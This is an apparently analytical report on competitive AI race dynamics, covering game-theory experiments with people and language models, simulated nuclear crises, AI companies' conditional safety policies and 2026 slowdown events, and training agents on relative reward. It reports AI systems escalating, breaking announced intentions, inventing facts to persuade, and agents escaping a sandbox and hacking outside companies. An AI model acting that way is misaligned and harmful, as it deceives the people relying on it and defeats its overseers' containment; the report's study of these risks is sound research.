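Each round is the deadlock from the first section, but the whole race can be a different game. Over nine rounds, two players who always play safe expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. If both always play unsafe, each expects (1 − *p*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *p*), where *p* is the maximum risk. If one always plays unsafe and the other always plays safe, the unsafe player expects (1 − *p*)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − *p*), and the safe player gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

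| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

The race is a social dilemma when the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, because two unsafe players then do far worse than two safe ones, but not when it is 10 percent, because they then do slightly better. If players had to stick to one kind of move, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma only at maximum risks between about 13 and 51 percent, which no group faced.

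But players could switch between safe and unsafe moves, which makes unconditional safety easy to exploit. Suppose one player in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent makes an unsafe first move and is safe after that, while the other is always safe. The first player finishes half a step ahead with 100 + 2.4 + 8 = 110.4 points and only a 10 percent chance of losing them, while the other gets 8.6. Starting safely and then copying the rival is a better defence. Domingos and Han find that, among four simple strategies, this is the only equilibrium at 90 percent. At 60 percent, both players are unsafe throughout in every equilibrium, so each gets 27.2 instead of the 59 they would get if both were always safe.

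Real players did not behave so differently in the two groups. The main analysis covers 338 people and leaves out the first round. They played unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. At the 90 percent maximum, a winner who had played unsafe 56.4 percent of the time had about a 51 percent chance of losing everything.

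Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. They expected safer play at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, to predict unsafe moves. They added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. Its higher rate of unsafe play is only weak evidence that risk matters. The groups took part at different times, and the share of participants from South Africa was 69 percent in the 10 percent group and 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in unsafe play between the groups could easily be due to chance.

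The clearest other pattern Domingos and Han found was that people tended to answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves. In a regression that treats each influence separately, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe move in the next round by about 2.4. But some pairs may be more reckless than others. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the link was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

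The evidence about falling behind is less solid than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result is barely significant, and is not significant if the analysis ignores what players did in the first round. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The rules of the game could also explain the pattern. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was hopelessly behind could collect the higher payoff from unsafe moves at no risk, which is not true of a developer losing a real race.

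Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. But cautious people played unsafe about as often as bold ones, which shows that unsafe play did not depend on having people who like risk. This matters for proposals to make AI safer by putting cautious people in charge.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

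Pham and colleagues also report how often five of the models played unsafely at each maximum risk. The human figures from the original experiment are included for comparison.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
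| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models responded to the risk more than people did, and the two GPT models hardly responded. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, acting unsafely in almost every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. This pattern would also earn a pair the most points.

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its moves depended much less on what its rival had just done. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The rival's previous move carried 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. For Claude Sonnet 5 it carried 51 percent, close to the human figure, even though Claude played unsafe less than half as often.

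People also varied far more. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of 760 players into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two. If many companies relied on the same model, their decisions could be much more alike than those of human managers.

A short instruction can matter more than the choice of model. Telling a model that its company's executive was very fond of risk, rather than very averse to it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. An AI agent's conduct in a race may therefore depend heavily on what its principal tells it. Each of the rates above also describes a model with a particular prompt, not a settled disposition.

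It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its choices depended on which letter stood for which move. The larger models may understand the game better, but sensible-looking moves don't prove that they do.

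In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. The unsafe share did not rise steadily with the number of players, unlike in several of the race models. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these results don't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

### One-off dilemmas

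The race is only one kind of game. Cobben and colleagues gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios, each written to match one of six standard games, about topics such as autonomous weapons, election manipulation and medical malpractice. They counted how often two copies of the same model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

| Game | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% | 98% |
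| Battle of the sexes (the coffee-shop game) | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Coordination (any matching choice will do) | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| No conflict | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The overall average was 61 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, Grok 4.1 Fast almost always defected and Claude Opus 4.5 almost always cooperated. The models did better in chicken, probably because mutual defection there is catastrophic for both players.

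The stag hunt results are worrying because neither side gains by cheating a cooperative partner in that game, so cooperation should be easier than in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet GPT-5.2 reached the best outcome in only 31 percent of stag hunts, compared with 59 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite, reaching it in 85 percent of stag hunts and 18 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. If models like GPT-5.2 advised two developers, turning the developers' prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt might not be enough to end their race.

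Presentation also affected the models' choices. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken by about 11 percentage points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the numbers, models defected in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. Models seem to treat a bare payoff table as a game theory problem and a story as a problem in which the consequences for others matter.

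The researchers also tried adding institutions to the scenarios. A trusted mediator that privately advised each side helped most, raising the rate of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Letting the sides exchange messages helped overall but made outcomes worse in the game of chicken, where the share of mutual crashes rose from 6 to 26 percent. Models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve.

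### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through crises of up to 40 turns. Unlike a one-off choice, these crises gave players the chance to threaten, bluff and retaliate. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident made an action more aggressive than its player had intended, and only that player knew it was an accident.

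At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that starts with alerts and posturing, and after only 18 percent of actions at or above a tactical nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a lesser action by GPT-5.2.

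No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may have made escalation easier for models to learn than surrender. The game's rules may be a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's territorial gain was the other's loss, so the players, like the rank-seekers in the first section, had little to bargain over except avoiding all-out war. These results are better evidence of how models pursue a contest that rewards escalation than of whether they would start one.

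The differences between games are more informative, because the basic rules stayed the same. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and their game ended by turn 7. Each copy of Claude rated the other's threats as highly credible, but this led both to escalate instead of holding back. In its four games without a deadline against other models, GPT-5.2's restraint only invited pressure, and it lost all four.

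GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with deadlines than in open-ended ones. Its typical peak level of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threats of strategic nuclear attack, and it won six of the eight games with deadlines. In one of them, it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign just after Gemini had predicted more restraint. This fits Tan's argument that restraint is hardest to sustain near the end of a race. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause. A developer that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have judged it far more peaceful than it was.

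Claude's announcements also became less reliable as the stakes rose. When the stakes were low, it did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. At intermediate levels of escalation, it went further than announced in 70 percent of cases. Its record of honesty at low stakes therefore gave its rivals false confidence that it would keep its word at higher ones. An agreement between developers would face the same problem if each judged the other by how it had kept minor promises.

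### What role-play and small stakes can show

We can't use the 56 percent of unsafe moves to predict how often AI companies will cut corners. The participants were playing for about £2, and a setback only took back money they had just won. Some may have cared more about beating a stranger than about the money. Company leaders have far more to lose and to gain, so it is unclear whether larger stakes would make them more careful.

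A more basic limitation is that unsafe moves in the experiment could not cause a disaster for anyone else. A winner's setback did not hurt the rival. In the models of the last two sections, restraint depends on the risk of a disaster that would harm every developer. Neither the experiment with people nor its repetition with language models includes that risk, so they can test whether players copy each other's recklessness but not whether a shared danger would make them stop.

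The gap between role-play and reality is smaller for language models in one respect. A model advising a defence ministry also receives a written description of a crisis and writes a recommendation, so its answer in a simulation could resemble its answer in a real crisis. It might still behave differently if it recognised a test. Cobben and colleagues found signs of this in only 0.34 percent of the written reasoning they examined, though such a check misses anything the model does not write down. A larger problem is that small changes in wording had large effects on the results, and a real ministry's prompt would differ from a researcher's in hundreds of ways.

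These objections apply less to comparisons within one simulation than to the rates themselves. If adding numerical payoffs makes the same model less cooperative in the same scenario, then how a problem is presented to an adviser can affect its advice, whatever the true rate of cooperation. Domingos and Han propose further comparisons of this kind, such as letting players communicate, monitor each other or agree to slow down. Two other comparisons would bear directly on the race models. One is a race in which some participants have no rival, which would show how much risk people take without competition. The other is a race in which one player's setback makes both players lose their winnings.

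## How AI developers and states have behaved under competition

Real AI developers, unlike the players in those simulations, can cause a disaster that also harms their rivals. Their conduct is therefore relevant to the models in which shared danger leads to restraint, though nobody can test how they would have acted in 2026 if the payoffs had been different.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

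The leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which safeguards a model needs before they train or release it. Several make an exception if a rival goes ahead with weaker safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the total risk would then be small. It said that if it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

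OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Before using it, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that whether it followed its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

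Anthropic changed its policy again in February 2026. It dropped a pledge to stop training models it could not make safe enough, and replaced it with a narrower commitment to delay development if it considered itself the leader and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

Such clauses can discourage a rival from weakening its safeguards, because it knows its advantage may not last. But they also mean that one careless company can lead the others to weaken theirs. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 100, and three companies are at 80 until one drops to 40. Under OpenAI's condition, the other two could drop to 41. Without that condition, they could drop to 40 or lower. Companies could also lower their safeguards because they mistakenly believe a rival has done so, since they see only part of each other's testing and security.

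Anthropic's 2024 reasoning resembles the threshold game against a rival that is sure to race, and it fails in the same way if a second careless developer adds further danger. Every company could also use this reasoning at the same time, so several could each call their own contribution to the danger small while the total grew.

The 2026 version makes the leader responsible for restraint. When leads last only a few months, two companies can each believe the other is ahead, so neither thinks it has to wait. A leader that does wait may also tempt a laggard to overtake it, as in the case Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

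### From the July letter to the November delay

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

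A week later, on 28 July, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Neither the signatories nor OpenAI promised to slow down by any particular date.

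OpenAI nevertheless slowed down within weeks. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause covered only parts of OpenAI's frontier work, and on 3 September the company released GPT-6 Astra, which *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes as a major advance in science, coding and cybersecurity. Three days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

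Altman then told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The next day, 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
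2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and left the other two to joint action. The first step makes a company easier to observe but does not slow it down. This order makes sense if delays in monitoring tempt developers to cheat.

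By that night, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had publicly agreed with Amodei (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had opposed slowing down two days earlier. If the others were sincere, their statements are evidence against a deadlock, in which developers would prefer a race to joint restraint. But the statements don't show whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both games everyone would prefer joint restraint to a race.

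On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and that it is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety-related work.

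Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lotz reported that on the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people.

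### How much time these measures buy

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, and Lifland (2026) gives the median estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
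|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout AI's takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout AI's takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

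Delaying the training run gains little time, partly because Anthropic's other research continues. When training begins in January, Anthropic can use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime. A waiting period gains more time because it applies to each new model, and the delays accumulate if each generation of AI helps to build the next.

These figures depend on a forecasting model, and Lifland thinks the 2–3 day estimate is slightly too low. The estimate for the 60–90-day wait also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. But Lifland and Amodei are measuring different things, so both could be right. A six-week delay may erase much of a company's commercial lead while barely changing when the world has to face dangerous AI.

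They disagree more deeply about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he rejects a full pause because he believes that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not get there first. Lifland thinks many years are needed and wants AI research paused as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If no deal were possible and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

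*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies slowed down to take an extra year or two, they would use up that lead unless China also slowed down. This helps explain why Amodei combines pacing with talks with China and controls on exports to it.

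### Whether the slowdowns contradict the race models

No developer in a one-off prisoner's dilemma should slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each did, but this is only weak evidence that they are in a different game. OpenAI's agents had just attacked other companies, so it had reason to stop and fix them even if it had no rivals. And if Anthropic's delay set it back only a few days, the delay is weak evidence of what the company would do if restraint meant losing the lead.

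Anthropic's share price rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. If investors had expected the delay to make Anthropic lose the race, the price should have fallen. But the rise is weak evidence that caution benefits a developer. It reflects only one morning's trading, Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and Nolan also reports rumours that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

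It is also hard to tell whether one company's restraint led to another's. OpenAI paused in August, Amodei called for pacing in September, and Anthropic delayed its training run in November. The companies may have been responding to each other, or both may have been responding to the Hugging Face attack. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if that incident had happened to it. Richardson's evidence from before the First World War had the same weakness. Comparing a rival's training schedules from before and after it learned of Anthropic's delay would provide better evidence.

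Outsiders cannot yet be sure how real the delay is. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham. The evaluators now working at Anthropic could give a more reliable answer if they are free to publish their findings.

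Even a genuine delay would not show that mutual restraint is stable. In the pacing models, restraint lasts because each developer expects its rival to respond and would not benefit from secretly speeding up. Anthropic set its minimum delay on its own, with no agreement that anyone could break. Its decision in January on whether to extend the delay will be more informative, because it will have seen what its rivals did during it.

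### Racing to the top

Amodei uses the idea of a "race to the top" to explain why a company that fears a race takes part in one. In his account, a safety-minded company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers then pushes others to adopt them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practices.

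Competition can therefore reward more than speed. If careful companies attract better researchers, safety can improve a company's competitive position, and the payoffs move towards harmony. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience. It is also easier for a company to follow a rival in publishing a safety report than to postpone a profitable model, and the practices that help with hiring may not be the ones that prevent a disaster.

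Amodei acknowledges that this strategy works best for the leader and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety, and drawing others into both. Mowshowitz doubts that the extra speed is worth it, since Amodei concedes that a company can raise standards without being first.

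A reader of StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with a hypothetical. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and a 60 percent chance when anyone else does, Anthropic would make the world less safe by stopping alone. This is another instance of Tan's saviour premium, and it assumes that rivals will go just as fast whatever Anthropic does.

### The White House Accord and the charge of regulatory capture

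The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a common rule. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amodei says it calls for industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

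The commitments are voluntary and do not limit how fast companies develop AI, but they could make later limits easier to enforce if the auditors report how far each company's internal development has progressed. An auditor who checks only whether a company has a safety team would do little to shorten the monitoring lag.

Amodei wants binding legislation that would also let the government block dangerous models, including those that companies train and use only internally. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend the rules to serve themselves, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic could benefit from rules that cost a small competitor proportionally more than a large company, or from a limit on the pace of AI development that preserved its lead.

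But parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company seeking only protection. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm even when they complied with the new rules. Anthropic may also want regulation for the innocent reason Bueno de Mesquita suggested, that it would bind rivals too.

Companies' lobbying is better evidence of their position than what their leaders write. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator quoted by Curi and colleagues, says technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. If AI companies supported a speed limit in September but worked against the details once Congress drafted them, their public statements would be a poor guide to how they see the payoffs.

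### Whether the United States and China are in the same race

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown in AI development, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China will race whatever the US does, racing is the best response in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. His argument therefore depends less on game theory than on the factual claim that China won't pause.

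There is plenty of evidence that American leaders see a race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note, and the Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning. China's stated aims look different. The "AI Plus" plan that its State Council issued in August 2025 sets targets for how widely the economy should use AI, not for reaching AGI first. This is consistent with Rendall and colleagues' view that China is not yet set on racing to superintelligence, though public plans can leave out secret projects.

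China also appears to have much less computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but a state that put winning the race first would presumably want more large sites than China seems to have. Export controls and a shortage of advanced chips could also explain the gap, so it does not prove that China lacks ambition.

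Chinese models are closer to the frontier than that figure suggests. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), estimated that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model in early December. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap may be larger.

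China could be close behind the United States without trying to overtake it. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps developers follow a leader without taking the lead. To the extent that Chinese companies rely on it, an American slowdown would slow them too, even without an agreement. The American lead would then last longer during a pause than Bessent's argument implies.

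The United States and China may also be competing for different things. According to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have described five separate AI races between the two countries. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If the first country to reach AGI would gain less than American leaders expect, those leaders are basing their decisions on the wrong payoffs.

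Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there is little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI and that American talk of one could help to bring it about. In the stag hunt from the first section, a developer should be careful only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will be careful. A Chinese official who put that chance at 75 percent would favour care. If American speeches about dominating the world through AI lowered the estimate to 60 percent, speed would become the better choice, even though the technology had not changed. American officials could then cite China's new programme as proof that they had been right about a race.

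This mechanism is plausible, but the case for it would be stronger with evidence that Chinese plans changed in response to American statements. Chip controls, commercial ambition and the success of American models could all have the same effect, and Chinese leaders have their own reasons to want powerful AI. Still, leaders act on what they believe. In Kreps and colleagues' collection about attacks on AI projects, Karl Mueller argues that a state may strike because it fears a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, even if no such weapon is possible.

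Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other, so a quick and transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage in effect replies that speed itself is the problem, because rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, which states in a close race have reason to avoid.

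Despite competition between the United States and China, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. A hotline could keep either side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack, without requiring them to slow down or trust each other's promises. Verifying a limit on military AI would be much harder, because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", which would require military systems to carry recognisable features such as watermarks or distinct hardware. Inspectors could then tell military from civilian AI without seeing all of a country's secrets, though a cheating state could leave these features out.

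## What happens when AI systems are trained to beat rivals

A company that buys an AI sales agent usually wants it to outsell other companies' agents, so developers have a commercial reason to train agents to win. In experiments, models trained or told to beat rivals have lied, broken truces and threatened competitors without being asked. It is less clear how much of this conduct comes from rivalry itself.

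### Reward for a task and reward for winning

Developers train a model by letting it attempt a task many times and making high-scoring attempts more likely. If a sales agent scores a point for every accurate product description, its rivals' work doesn't affect its score. Under relative reward, it scores a point whenever a customer prefers its description to a rival's.

Comparisons like this are useful in training because people find it easier to say which of two descriptions they prefer than to rate each one, and because conditions that affect both rivals, such as a bad month for sales, cancel out. But an agent rewarded for beating a rival can also gain by making the rival do worse. It also can't keep its score by maintaining the same quality of work, because each improvement by the rival lowers that score.

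Suppose two equally good sales agents compete for 100 customers. If one makes up a product feature and the other is honest, the first wins 60 customers instead of 50. Fines for lying cost it, on average, as much as losing 4 customers. The table shows one agent's score.

| | Rival is honest | Rival invents features |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 | 40 |
| Invents features | 56 | 46 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The reward includes no term for lying, but inventing features is the dominant strategy, so both agents do it and each ends up with 46 instead of 50. Honesty would become dominant only if the average fine were worth more than 10 customers.

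Relative reward can also cause trouble inside a team. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) considers agents that work on a task together and are each rewarded according to how much they contributed. An agent can then gain by exaggerating its contribution, or by hiding its methods so that no other agent can take credit for them. Adding an AI grader to look for bad conduct may not solve the problem, because as long as the conduct still raises the score, training also favours doing it less visibly.

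### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but stay true to the source.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both and each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them chose, a method called rejection fine-tuning. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each simulated person had thought of the two versions. The trained model then competed against the original model on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles in each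 setting.

GPT-4o checked every message for misconduct. In sales pitches, it looked for conduct that American consumer law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive. In campaign statements and posts, it looked for disinformation, defined as any number or statistic that the source did not contain. It also looked for populist phrases such as "take back" in campaign statements, and for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in posts. El and Zou labelled 100 messages by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, though it had missed 4 of the 10 cases of unsafe encouragement.

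In El and Zou's main results, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation.

The gains and the rises in misconduct are measured on different scales. The gains are percentage points above a tie, so "6.3 percent" means that the trained model won 56.3 percent of the choices against its untrained version. The rises in misconduct are relative to its rate before training, which was low in most cases. The two sales figures also come from different training methods, and the election figures come from two different models. The table shows these rises next to the gains for the same model and method.

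| Setting | Model and method | Choices won | Misconduct | Before | After | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | 12.5% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |
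| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 16.3% |

The rise in social media disinformation is the best supported of these results. Qwen's posts with added figures rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, and repeated checks gave almost the same counts. In one post, Qwen raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The sales result is much weaker. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged 2.54 percent both before and after training. The whole 14 percent rise comes from the other check.

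Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent even though the posts became more popular. Qwen's rate after training was still lower than Llama's before training, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the training.

Lying was easy because the simulated audience saw only the two messages and could not tell a true detail from an invented one. One pitch from a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the original description did not mention silicone. A real customer might check the listing or return the case, and El and Zou note that real users may penalise fabrication.

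The results also depend on how the simulated people are described. In the main experiment, they had biographies, such as one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then tried people described only by traits such as age, education and income. Training increased the models' appeal at least as much on average as in the main experiment, and misrepresentation and populism still rose. But election disinformation did not rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

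The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people. In a test with 38 participants, 56 percent of 925 choices favoured the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's. But these participants could not check the claims either, and the test did not measure whether invented details persuaded them.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry. El and Zou did not train a model on ratings of single messages, so a model trained to please an audience without a rival might invent just as much. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that rewarding a model for an audience's choices can make it less accurate, even when it is instructed to be accurate.

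### Claude models in Vending-Bench Arena

Larger models have behaved worse in a longer contest. Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. They are instructed to maximise their profits relative to their rivals' and warned that only the most profitable will be allowed to continue.

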